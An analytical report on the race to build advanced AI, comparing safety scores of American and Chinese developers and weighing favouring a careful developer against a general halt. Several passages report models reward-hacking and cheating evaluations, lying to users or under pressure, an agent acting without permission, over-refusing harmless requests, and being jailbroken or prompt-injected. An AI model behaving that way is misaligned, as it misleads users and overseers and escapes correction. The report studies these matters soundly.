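"Racing to the Precipice" models *n* teams racing to build AI without knowing their own or each other's capability. In the model, *μ* is how much capability matters relative to skimping on safety, and *e* is how much each team minds a rival winning. If *μ* is at least *en*, the teams take no risk. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*). With *μ* and *e* both at 1, it is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. If *e* falls to 0.5 and *μ* stays at 1, two teams take no risk, but five still run a 60% chance of disaster. This is a toy model, not a forecast, but it shows how a third company could increase the danger even if its founders are just as careful as everyone else.

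The calculation changes when all the teams know one another's capabilities. Let *Δ* be the leader's capability advantage over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, which would also be its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team, where *e* is enmity, so it has no reason to overtake as long as the leader's safety is no higher than *Δ*/*e*. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.2 if enmity is 1, and up to 0.4 if enmity is 0.5.

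This is a simple version of a usable lead, the time a developer could spend on safety before its nearest rival, of any nationality, caught up. It also shows how nationality can matter in a race between companies. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that all teams felt the same enmity towards each other, but noted that enmities could differ. If Anthropic would mind losing to DeepSeek, a Chinese company, more than losing to Google, it would take more risk against DeepSeek than against Google at the same distance. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *AI race* adds that a race between governments could make war between great powers more likely than a race between private firms would.

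The model gives less support to the idea of backing a careful developer. Its teams all want the same things and differ in safety only because of their position in the race. The model leaves out founders' convictions and company culture. Suppose we add a team that refuses to lower its safety below some level. The winner is the team with the highest *c* − *s*, so this team would lose to an equally capable team that chose a lower safety level. Its caution would then not reduce the risk, because only the winner's safety counts. In the model, a careful developer makes a difference only if it is more capable than its rivals or persuades them to slow down too.

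Following this logic, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, and merging teams, but they do not suggest picking a favourite. They also find that disaster is least likely when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, which is a problem for an industry with public leaderboards.

### Ranking the leaders

Wright thinks it matters which company wins because the president opposes meaningful regulation, which leaves companies freer to be irresponsible, and because the first company to reach a threshold such as AGI might stay dominant for a long time. He tentatively picked Hassabis over Amodei and Altman. Hassabis had said at Davos that he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other company joined, and he had long wanted an international AI project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Wright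 contrasts this with Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which democracies use superior AI to gain a lasting military advantage over authoritarian states. He thinks Amodei is sincere but misguided, and suspects that Altman puts corporate goals ahead of values, since OpenAI brought advertising to ChatGPT after Altman had called the idea "uniquely unsettling".

Wright compares companies, but his choice depends on how each leader thinks about other countries. His ranking also conflicts with the safety index, which puts Anthropic first and Google DeepMind third. Wright judged the leaders partly by their public statements, and the Future of Life Institute found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. Wright himself noted that Hassabis's answer at Davos was easy to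 give, because nobody expects all the other companies to agree.

One of Wright's readers pointed out that a chief executive isn't the whole company. Hassabis answers to Alphabet, so trusting him means trusting Alphabet's executives too. Anthropic is independent, but the reader thought a government might find it easier to nationalise. The reader also considered Anthropic's culture the best on long-term risks, although a friend who worked there said that careerists had diluted it.

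People worried about extinction have also ranked companies by imagining mergers. In an online debate in 2026, one participant thought that OpenAI taking over Anthropic by force wouldn't make extinction less likely, because other companies would keep racing and OpenAI's leaders were less trustworthy. They thought Alphabet taking over both would help, because it has better security and less commercial need for rapid progress. Someone replied that a race between two companies is safer than one between three, because each is 1.5 times as likely to win and so gains more from investing in safety. In the no-information version of the race model, going from three teams to two also raises *s* by a factor of 1.5, unless *s* reaches total safety first.

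Another participant asked what would happen if only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind existed, without xAI, Meta or China. They thought xAI and China pushed the three leaders to race harder and were more difficult to make deals with. The three had jointly condemned Chinese companies that distilled their models, while xAI had not. This comes close to dividing the field by conduct instead of nationality, since it groups xAI, an American company, with China. Even so, the participant named the American companies individually and treated China as a single competitor.

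The replies exposed a difficulty with the thought experiment. One person was sure that xAI and Meta were bad for humanity, but couldn't picture a world without China. Another argued that xAI had fallen behind after all eleven of Musk's co-founders left, and that a takeover might speed up the race by giving its computing power to a more competent company. A careless developer is less dangerous if it can't build a frontier model, so removing it could increase the danger.

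### Whether any company should have this role

Some people object to asking which company deserves to lead. In *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers*, a Daily Wire opinion piece, Nathan Leamer of the advocacy group Build American AI attacks Anthropic's policy paper on China. He writes that trusting Anthropic's judgment, adopting its safety rules and treating its interests as the nation's would be "as narrow as it is undemocratic". He accuses the company of using real dangers to justify regulation that would entrench its position. He thinks the larger threat from China is cheap models that are good enough for most businesses, and he wants American models and computing power to become the world's standard.

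The charge is unfair to the paper in one respect, because Anthropic argues there for a lead by American companies as a group. It applies better to the general idea of choosing a careful developer. Neither a newsletter writer nor a panel of seven experts has public authority to choose who should control a very powerful technology. But spreading American AI as widely as possible would also leave private companies in charge, including those with the weakest safety practices. If nobody chooses between companies, market competition determines which one leads, and it doesn't necessarily favour the careful one. Leamer's argument is stronger as a case for public rules that bind every developer than as a case for ignoring the differences between them, though he doesn't want such rules either.

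A careful company could also become too powerful. *Will there be an AI hegemon*, a LessWrong post, considers whether one company could reach "escape velocity", after which others could no longer check its power, and names Anthropic as the developer most likely to believe this is possible. The post argues that a single dominant power, whether a company or a government, is much less likely if the move to superintelligence takes ten years, because threatened states would have time to form coalitions. A large lead over its rivals would give a careful developer more time for safety work, but it would also make that developer harder to stop if trusting it proved to be a mistake.

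## The case that no present developer is safe enough to favour

The case for favouring a careful developer assumes that its care would make enough of a difference. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject that assumption in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Their claim covers "any company or group, anywhere on the planet", as quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*. If they are right, ranking developers or countries would not identify one that could build superintelligence safely, because none of them knows how.

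Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has shifted since 2023 from alignment research towards policy. He and Soares compare companies in *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the book's website. They accept that many people see Anthropic as the leader on safety, but they think observers are "grading on a curve", because Anthropic has changed its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it couldn't meet them. They also don't expect careless companies to fail through incompetence. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years, and Boeing's managers played down a flaw in the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people, yet both are still major companies.

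Some people who have worked at the leading companies say similar things. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, as writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied that the company was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

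### Why better safety practices might not be enough

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains MIRI's reasoning. An automated process produces a model's behaviour by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can reliably read a goal from the weights or write one into them. A developer can test what a model does, but can't say with confidence why it does it or how it would act in a very different situation. Current models still engage in reward hacking and lie to users, although their developers try to prevent it. Scher and colleagues expect alignment to be much harder for a system that could overpower people, because nobody could correct a mistake afterwards.

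A better safety grade may not mean a much lower risk of losing control, because tests and outside reviews can reveal that a model is misaligned but don't supply a way to fix it. A careful developer that found misalignment would have to stop, and stopping would help only until a rival built the same thing.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, apply this reasoning to countries. They assume it would be "similarly bad" for China or the United States to build superintelligence first, because the system would probably be misaligned either way. In their own judgment, the risk of losing control is high whether the American government runs a national project or leaves companies mostly alone, and low only if the world halts frontier development. In terms of the earlier *p* × *V* calculation, they think *p* is so low for everyone that it hardly matters which government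 has the higher *V*.

### How high the risk has to be

Whether delay is better than choosing a leader depends on how likely each developer is to fail. Suppose a careless developer has a 90% chance of losing control of a superintelligence and a careful one has an 80% chance. Putting the careful one in front removes 10 points of risk and leaves 80. Suppose instead that a delay for everyone would halve each developer's risk. Even with the careless developer still in front, that would remove 45 points. The comparison comes out differently if the chances of failure are 20% and 5%:

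| Careless developer's risk | Careful developer's risk | Removed by putting the careful one in front | Removed by a delay that halves the careless one's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 10 points | 45 points |
| 20% | 5% | 15 points | 10 points |

The figures are invented, but the comparison follows a general rule. Let *h* be the careless developer's risk, *l* the careful developer's, and *r* the share of the risk that a delay would remove. Delay is better when *rh* is greater than *h* − *l*, or when *r* is greater than 1 − *l*/*h*. If the two risks are 90% and 80%, a delay has to remove more than about 11% of the risk to be the better choice, but if they are 20% and 5%, it has to remove more than 75%.

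Strictly, then, the choice depends on the ratio between the two risks. But that ratio can't be large when both risks are high. If the careful developer's risk is 80%, the careless one's can be at most 1.25 times as high, because no risk exceeds 100%. If the careful developer's risk is 5%, the careless one's could be up to 20 times as high, so choosing between them could matter more than time.

Most published estimates are well below 80%. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. They also cite Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, who put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and Dario Amodei, who has said 10% to 25%. These estimates concern AI in general, so they don't give the risk from any particular company, but they show that many worried people don't share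 the near certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. Kraus's review of their book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), treats the book's main premises as open, and *The IABIED statement is not literally true* argues that the book's central sentence is probably false if taken literally.

MIRI's case for a halt doesn't require near certainty of extinction. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance is unacceptable. That is a strong reason to want delay, but if the average risk were 10%, one company could still be several times as dangerous as another.

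The table also assumes that delay is certain and has no drawbacks. If the risk is 90% under one leader and 80% under the other, a campaign for a delay that would halve the 90% risk needs at least a 22% chance of success to reduce expected risk as much as a guaranteed change of leader. A change of leader is not guaranteed either, so both options are uncertain.

### Delay for everyone

LessWrong commenter Thane Ruthenis favoured delay in a reply to Zvi's *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (2025). Zvi had complained that the American government was throwing away its advantages over China, including its chips. Ruthenis thought mistakes that slowed American AI were good. He considered the argument that American companies should be ahead because they were more safety-conscious or easier to reform, but said he would rather have about three more years before AGI. He took more seriously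 the idea that keeping chips in Western hands would make a later ban easier to enforce, but would still have given up that advantage for a few more years.

His trade works only if China doesn't use the time to catch up and overtake. Ruthenis expected Chinese companies to follow American ones rather than race them, though another commenter, sanxiyn, replied that DeepSeek's model design was quite innovative. That expectation looks weaker in late 2026. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Scher and colleagues estimate that if American companies paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

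They therefore propose a halt led by both countries, with each able to check the other. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

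A cap on computing power would not limit AI capability for long if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. After five years, matching a model trained today at the limit of 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²¹, and a developer could do it without any monitoring. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban some AI research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could check compliance but leaves open which research to ban. That would be hard to negotiate, since the same work on algorithms can make ordinary products cheaper and dangerous systems easier to build.

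Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until alignment researchers have a record of success over several years, which might take decades. They think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They concede that a halt would delay benefits, give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and give governments powers they could abuse. They still think a halt is less likely to lead to authoritarian rule than the present course, which could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcement might require limited military action, and cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

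### Arguments against racing that don't depend on alignment

Some people argue that the United States should not win the race to superintelligence even if its system would certainly be aligned. If China were about to build a system that could disable the American nuclear arsenal, they expect that Congress would threaten a nuclear strike rather than submit, and that China would reason the same way about an American system. They argue that a moratorium would give both countries years to negotiate, though they accept that it would probably still be backed by nuclear threats.

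Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, also warn of a pre-emptive strike. But the two law professors doubt that even very advanced AI could neutralise China's nuclear weapons, many of which aren't connected to networks. If they are right, China would have less reason to strike first, though it still might if its leaders believed they were about to lose their deterrent.

Arbel and Tokson mainly argue that a country that gets a new military capability first has only a temporary advantage, which it could make permanent only by conquering or disabling its rival. Knowledge about AI also spreads to competitors. OpenAI overtook Google using the transformer, a model design that Google had published in 2017. OpenAI kept quiet about how it made o1, its first reasoning model, but the release showed rivals that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel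 and Tokson conclude that going faster may speed up a country's competitors as well. They concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because those depend on factories and know-how that are difficult to copy.

If knowledge leaks between countries, it leaks between American developers too, so a careful company that pushes the frontier forward also shows careless ones what is possible. The careful company's lead might then be too short for much safety work.

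Arbel and Tokson call building superintelligence before solving alignment "collective suicide with extra steps", but they base their policy mainly on the argument that winning is worth less than politicians suppose. They think an American lead has some value, and they want the government to weigh it against safety as it would for drugs or cars. They therefore favour ordinary regulation, a measured pace at the frontier and international agreements, which fall well short of the halt MIRI proposes. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes the related argument that safety measures affect the race too little to matter.

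Arbel and Tokson are less convincing about short leads, since even a few months' advantage in hacking could matter a great deal. They acknowledge that self-improving AI could make a lead last, but expect limits on hardware and electricity to slow the self-improvement.

### Whether a careful leader would still help

If the chance of extinction is 90% with one developer in the lead and 80% with a more careful one, moving the lead to the careful developer doubles the chance of survival, from 10% to 20%. Anyone who calls a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable can't dismiss a ten-point difference as small. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the real difference is much less than ten points, because the practices on which companies differ don't solve alignment. Whether that is right depends on how hard alignment is.

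Some people defend a careful company's work on superintelligence by saying that, if it stopped, another company would do the work with worse methods. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* describes and rejects this defence, and complains that nobody who works directly on superintelligence has made it in an official capacity. The defence is stronger when a general delay isn't possible. If one is possible, the careful company helps make it difficult by going ahead.

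Careful developers may also help by producing research that others can use. Anthropic says it aims to develop better ways to make AI systems safe and to tell whether they are, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025). If knowledge leaks as easily as Arbel and Tokson think, these methods should spread too. This is a good reason to want such a company near the frontier, but a weaker reason to want it in first place. Rivals could use its published methods whether it came first or third, though careless ones might ignore them.

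A pause also needs someone to propose it. The same Future of Life Institute document quotes Anthropic as saying that, if safety proved unsolvable, its role would be to show that current techniques were insufficient and "to push for halting AI progress". Evidence from a company with a frontier model would be hard to dismiss as uninformed, and such a company also has something to give up.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes how one developer could start a pause. The developer would announce that it had stopped capabilities research, define the pause to suit its own teams, and move staff to alignment and products. If no other company followed, it could resume. This would set the company back less than stopping for good, but it would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding. Someone who trusts no present developer to build superintelligence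 could still care which one is ahead, because some are more likely than others to pause in this way.

A company's offer wouldn't bind governments. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, calls a treaty between the United States and China a "non-starter". He says that the Senate would have to ratify it and that the technology to verify a Chinese halt isn't ready. He expects the two presidents to negotiate only after an AI accident has killed many people. According to jacquesthibs, Trump said in November 2026 that he and Xi had agreed to work on "joint guardrails". Days earlier, the Communist Party's journal *Qiushi* had warned that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival, but did not call for slowing down.

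## How large the differences are within and between countries

Scores can partly show whether American developers differ from one another more than the United States differs from China. The comparison requires scores for several developers in each country, produced by the same people with the same method. The AI Safety Index comes closest to providing these for companies' safety practices. Most tests of the models themselves show a smaller gap between the two countries than the Index does.

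### How the panel reaches its scores

For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six domains. It chose the companies mainly by their position on a public leaderboard of model quality, and also wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the institute chose the companies in April, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in advanced research.

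The seven reviewers included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each reviewer graded the domains closest to their expertise against an absolute standard and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score.

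| Company | Country | Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | 2.08 |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| Alibaba | China | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | 1.02 |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | not graded |

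The older scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). In early December 2026, the institute's home page still listed the summer edition among its recent projects and no later winter edition, so the summer scores are the newest available.

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the seven reviewers disagreed. A different panel might well have reversed a small difference such as the one between Z.ai's 0.88 and xAI's 0.65. The letter grades are less precise than the scores, because an F covers everything below 0.7, including xAI's score, which was 0.05 short of a D-.

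### Range, variance and pairs

Excluding Mistral, the five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. The gap between the two countries is 1.04 points, about one letter grade.

Anthropic and xAI are 2.01 points apart, nearly twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages. The Chinese companies' range is only 0.41. By range, American companies clearly differ more from one another than the two countries do. But a range depends only on the two most extreme companies, while an average smooths out extremes. Ranges also tend to grow with the number of companies, and the institute graded more American companies than Chinese ones.

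Variance uses every company's score. The calculation splits the total variation among the eight companies into a part within countries and a part between them:

1. Take each company's distance from its own country's average and square it. The American squares add up to 2.57 and the Chinese ones to 0.11, so the total within countries is 2.68.
2. Take each country's distance from the average of all eight companies, which is 1.39. Square it and multiply by the number of companies in that country. This gives 0.77 for the United States and 1.28 for China, so the total between countries is 2.04 after rounding.
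3. Divide each part by the sum of the two, 4.72. About 57% of the variance lies within countries and 43% between them.

The claim holds here too, but narrowly. It just fails on another reasonable measure, the average difference between two American companies. Across the ten pairs, that average is 1.00, slightly less than the gap of 1.04 between the countries.

Nationality still helps predict a company's score. If each of the five American companies is paired with each of the three Chinese ones, the American company scores higher in 13 of the 15 pairs. The exceptions are xAI against Z.ai and xAI against Alibaba. Splitting the eight companies at random into groups of five and three would put only about 14% of the variance between the groups on average, a third of the actual figure. Of the 56 possible groups of three companies, only three, including the actual Chinese group, have an average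 of 0.74 or lower.

The results are nearly the same for the Winter 2025 scores. The gap between countries was 0.83, and the American companies' scores had a range of 1.57. About 61% of the variance was within countries, and the American company scored higher in 14 of the 15 cross-country pairs. Pairs of American companies differed by 0.86 on average, this time slightly more than the gap between countries.

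### How much depends on xAI and on the three leaders

The index covers so few companies that the finding that most variation lies within countries depends largely on one of them, xAI. It alone accounts for nearly half of the within-country variation. Without xAI, the within-country share of total variation falls from 57% to 26%, and the American company scores higher in every remaining cross-country pair. Removing Anthropic instead leaves the share at about 60%.

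xAI still belongs in the comparison, but people should hesitate to treat the 57% as a general fact about American companies. If xAI improved or stopped building frontier models, the same calculation would favour comparing countries.

The gap between American and Chinese companies also depends heavily on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which lead the safety index and make the most capable models on Artificial Analysis' index. Meta and xAI, the two American companies further behind, average 0.99 on safety, only about a quarter of a point above the Chinese average. In Winter 2025 the difference was about a tenth of a point. Among companies behind the frontier, the safety score is only weakly related to nationality.

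This may reflect the outside pressure on companies with more capable models, in which case a Chinese company that caught up might improve too. Or something about the United States, such as its researchers or public debate, may help produce companies that are both capable and relatively careful. The index isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because none of the Chinese companies in it has reached the frontier.

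### The answer changes by domain

The overall score hides large differences between the six domains. The table below converts the summer letter grades back into points. Because the letters appear to be rounded down, the last three columns are approximate. The American grades are in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, and the Chinese grades are in the order Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek.

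| Domain | American grades | Chinese grades | Gap between averages | American range | Variance within countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+, C+, C+, D+, D- | F, F, F | 1.8 | 1.6 | 27% |
| Safety frameworks | B-, C+, C, C-, D | D-, D-, F | 1.5 | 1.7 | 33% |
| Information sharing | B+, B-, B-, D+, D | D, D, D- | 1.3 | 2.3 | 56% |
| Governance and accountability | B, C, C-, D+, F | F, D-, F | 1.4 | 3.0 | 59% |
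| Existential safety | D+, D+, D, F, F | F, F, F | 0.7 | 1.3 | 65% |
| Current harms | B-, C, C, D-, F | C-, C-, D- | 0.1 | 2.7 | over 99% |

The gap between countries is largest in risk assessment and safety frameworks. In risk assessment, it is larger than the whole range among American companies. Even xAI does better than every Chinese company in both domains, which depend on what a company publishes about its tests and rules. There is almost no national gap in current harms, which covers models' performance on safety benchmarks and the damage people have reported. Z.ai and Alibaba get a C- in that domain, well above Meta and xAI. The gap was also small in Winter 2025, at about 0.3.

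The grades for current harms should be read with some caution because they combine test results with incidents. The reviewers failed xAI partly over reports that people had used its Grok model to mass-produce sexual images of children. They criticized Meta for child safety problems that led to a $375 million jury finding. They credited Alibaba with properly handling an incident in which its AI agent acted without permission. Lawsuits and reporters bring such harms to light, and both can uncover more in the United States. If Chinese companies' harms are less visible, as Erich Grunewald's argument about censorship suggests, some of their advantage in this domain comes from harms going undetected.

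The existential safety domain covers plans and research for keeping very powerful AI under control, so it is the most relevant to fears of misaligned systems. All three Chinese companies get an F, as do Meta and xAI, while the three leaders get no more than a D+. The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at these three, but graded them higher for their research and their support for outside researchers. Someone who cares mainly about loss of control could read these grades as support for comparing developers, since the American companies fall into two groups. But even the better group's grades are so low that they could also support distrust of every developer.

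### What a low score can mean

A company can get a low grade because it does little about safety or because it publishes little about what it does. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell which is the case. Its grading scale for risk assessment defines an F as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled", which combines a lack of evidence with a lack of control. If Alibaba ran thorough private tests for biological risks and published none of them, the reviewers would probably have to grade it as if it had run none.

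Five companies answered the institute's 35-question survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. The other four, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, missed a chance to supply non-public evidence. They also lost credit for information sharing, where answering the survey is one of the ten indicators. The effect may be modest. Z.ai answered and Alibaba didn't, but their overall scores differ by only 0.01.

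Comparison is harder still because many indicators measure voluntary self-governance, such as published safety frameworks, whistleblowing policies and international pledges, which is how American companies have usually shown that they take risk seriously. Chinese companies more often respond to laws, official standards and draft rules. The institute thinks this may partly explain why they make so few voluntary commitments. It gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain to help them account for the difference, and said it was "not obvious" whether companies were more likely to follow their own promises or draft government rules.

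Content labelling shows how a legal requirement can differ from a voluntary practice. Chinese rules require companies to label AI-written text, and the institute records that all three Chinese companies do so. It found no such labelling at Anthropic, Meta or xAI. But labelling is only one of 37 indicators, and it has little to do with the most serious risks. The institute found no binding national rules in China that explicitly address frontier AI risks, so an F for risk assessment can't be excused by saying that the law already covers those risks.

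These problems probably make the index understate the case for comparing by developer. If reviewers couldn't see some of what Chinese companies do, the gap between countries looks wider than it is. Chinese companies would also look more alike than they are, because Fs given for missing evidence can hide real differences. Missing evidence from xAI would have the opposite effect, making the spread among American companies look too wide. The institute also says its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture at any company. No one can correct for that from published material.

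### Tests of models

Testing models avoids some of these problems, because a model's answers don't depend on what its developer chooses to publish. But a test is only relevant here if it includes several models from both countries, and two of the most quotable results come from tests that don't.

The US government's test of DeepSeek's R1-0528, which Anthropic cites, groups the American comparison models together, so it doesn't show how much they differ from one another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, shows differences among American models but not between countries. Its researchers estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a method that gets past a model's safeguards on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a given area, such as chemical weapons. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find a method that worked in every area.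 For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers found no such method and put the likely cost above $14,000.

FAR.AI tested no Chinese model, so its result can't show whether safety differs more within countries or between them. It does help explain the differences among American developers. According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found had a known defence that other developers were already using in their products. On this account, xAI's weak safeguards reflect how much the company chose to invest in them, which is the kind of difference people have in mind when they compare developers.

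The Future of Life Institute collected results from four sets of tests that other organisations ran on models from both countries. All four cover the American models Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.3 from xAI, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 from Z.ai and Qwen3.6 Max from Alibaba. None covers Meta's model.

- Stanford's HELM Safety combines five tests, including resistance to attacks, social bias, and whether a model refuses harmless requests.
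- AIR-Bench, which Stanford also hosts, uses 5,694 prompts in 314 categories of risk and counts how often a model properly refuses.
- TrustLLM rates models on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics.
- The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, averages six tests of behaviour such as deception and resistance to manipulation. On this one, lower scores are better.

| Test | American average | Chinese average | American range | Variance within countries | Pairs in which the American model did better |
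|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 85% | 8 of 12 |
| AIR-Bench | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 96% | 3 of 12, with 1 tie |
| TrustLLM | 0.585 | 0.583 | 0.05 | over 99% | 4 of 12, with 3 ties |
| Center for AI Safety | 45.5 | 57.0 | 22.9 | 56% | 10 of 12 |

On three of the four measures, a developer's country predicts little about its score. Alibaba has the best score on HELM Safety, and Z.ai has the best on AIR-Bench. On the Center for AI Safety's tests, the variance divides within and between countries in almost the same proportions as on the overall safety index. American models have a real advantage on those tests, though Gemini scores worse than the models from Z.ai and Alibaba.

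The small differences in this table deserve little weight, partly because two of Gemini's numbers look wrong. Its HELM Safety score of 0.87 leaves out a zero on the social bias test. Including the zero would lower the score to 0.70 and the American average to 0.88, nearly the same as the Chinese average. The zero may come from how Gemini formatted its replies, since the test accepts only exact answers. On AIR-Bench, Gemini's overall score is lower than all four of its component scores, which is impossible for an average of the four. But even if the highest component score replaced the overall score, the American average would still be just below the Chinese one.

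A high refusal score can also come from refusing too much. Z.ai's model leads AIR-Bench at 0.94 but scores 0.46, the lowest of the seven, on the part of HELM Safety that measures whether a model balances caution with usefulness. It may be refusing harmless questions along with harmful ones, which would make it harder to misuse but also less useful.

### Honesty, virology and cheating

The Center for AI Safety's average hides conflicting results. One of its six tests, MASK, checks whether a model will lie under pressure about something it otherwise treats as true. Honesty under pressure is closer to alignment than refusing a stranger's request is, because a deceptive model is harder for its developer to correct. Lower scores are better. GPT-5.5 scored 9.9, Z.ai's model 15.8, Claude 17.1, DeepSeek's model 32.6, Alibaba's 38.5, Grok 48.3 and Gemini 53.8. The American models average 32 and the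 Chinese models 29.

The American advantage is much larger on refusing dangerous virology questions, where lower scores are again better, but only for some companies. Claude scored 42.3 and Grok 43.9, while the Chinese models scored between 98.4 and 100, and Gemini fell within their range at 99.5. Grok did nearly as well as Claude here, although reviewers failed xAI on current harms overall, so a developer's rank can depend on which risk is measured as much as a country's can.

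Gray Swan's tests of AI agents cover newer models and use private test items so that developers can't train on them. The seven models that reward-hacked least were all from OpenAI or Anthropic. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, more than xAI's Grok 4.7, and that both did worse than the open-weight models from the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot. Some American models therefore did better than the Chinese ones, and others did worse. The press reports don't give the Chinese models' rates, so country averages can't be calculated.

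Google's models also differ greatly from one another. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives Gemini 4 Neon a reward-hacking rate of 8%, almost 55 percentage points below Gemini 3.8 Flash. That gap is larger than the one between OpenAI's best model and Grok 4.7. The safety index and most arguments about developers rely on a single score per company, which leaves out this variation.

Results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, show a similar spread. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The most and least vulnerable models are both American. Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones, according to iAfrica, so whether a developer publishes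 its weights may predict the result better than its country does. Gray Swan built 12 of its tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model came last on this one, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

The Future of Life Institute calls benchmark performance "a floor", and one of its reviewers compared passing such tests to showing basic functionality. The results of all these tests mostly concern harmful use and the milder kinds of unintended behaviour that current models show.

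### Published weights

Refusal tests also don't account for users changing the model, which they can do with the open-weight models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. The institute found no safeguards in these models that would resist tampering, so Z.ai's high score on AIR-Bench applies only to the model as Z.ai distributes it.

None of the five American companies in the index publishes the weights of its frontier models, while two of the three Chinese companies do. To someone worried about terrorists or criminals, that difference could matter more than the similar averages on refusal tests. But the split between open and private weights doesn't follow nationality exactly. Mistral also publishes its frontier weights, as does Nvidia for models that the index leaves out, while Alibaba keeps its best model private, as the American companies in the index do.

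## Whether a developer's safety record lasts

The index and the model tests describe companies as they were in 2026. A policy that favours a careful developer has its main effect later, when someone builds systems powerful enough to escape control, and it helps only if the company is still careful then.

In the earlier made-up example, a careless leader has a 20% chance of losing control and a careful one has a 5% chance, so putting the careful company in front removes 15 percentage points of risk. If that company has only a probability *q* of staying careful, and otherwise becomes as risky as its rival, the expected benefit falls to 15 × *q* points. If *q* is 50%, that is 7.5 points, less than the 10 points that a general delay would remove in the same example. Favouring the careful company is better than the delay only if *q* is above two thirds.

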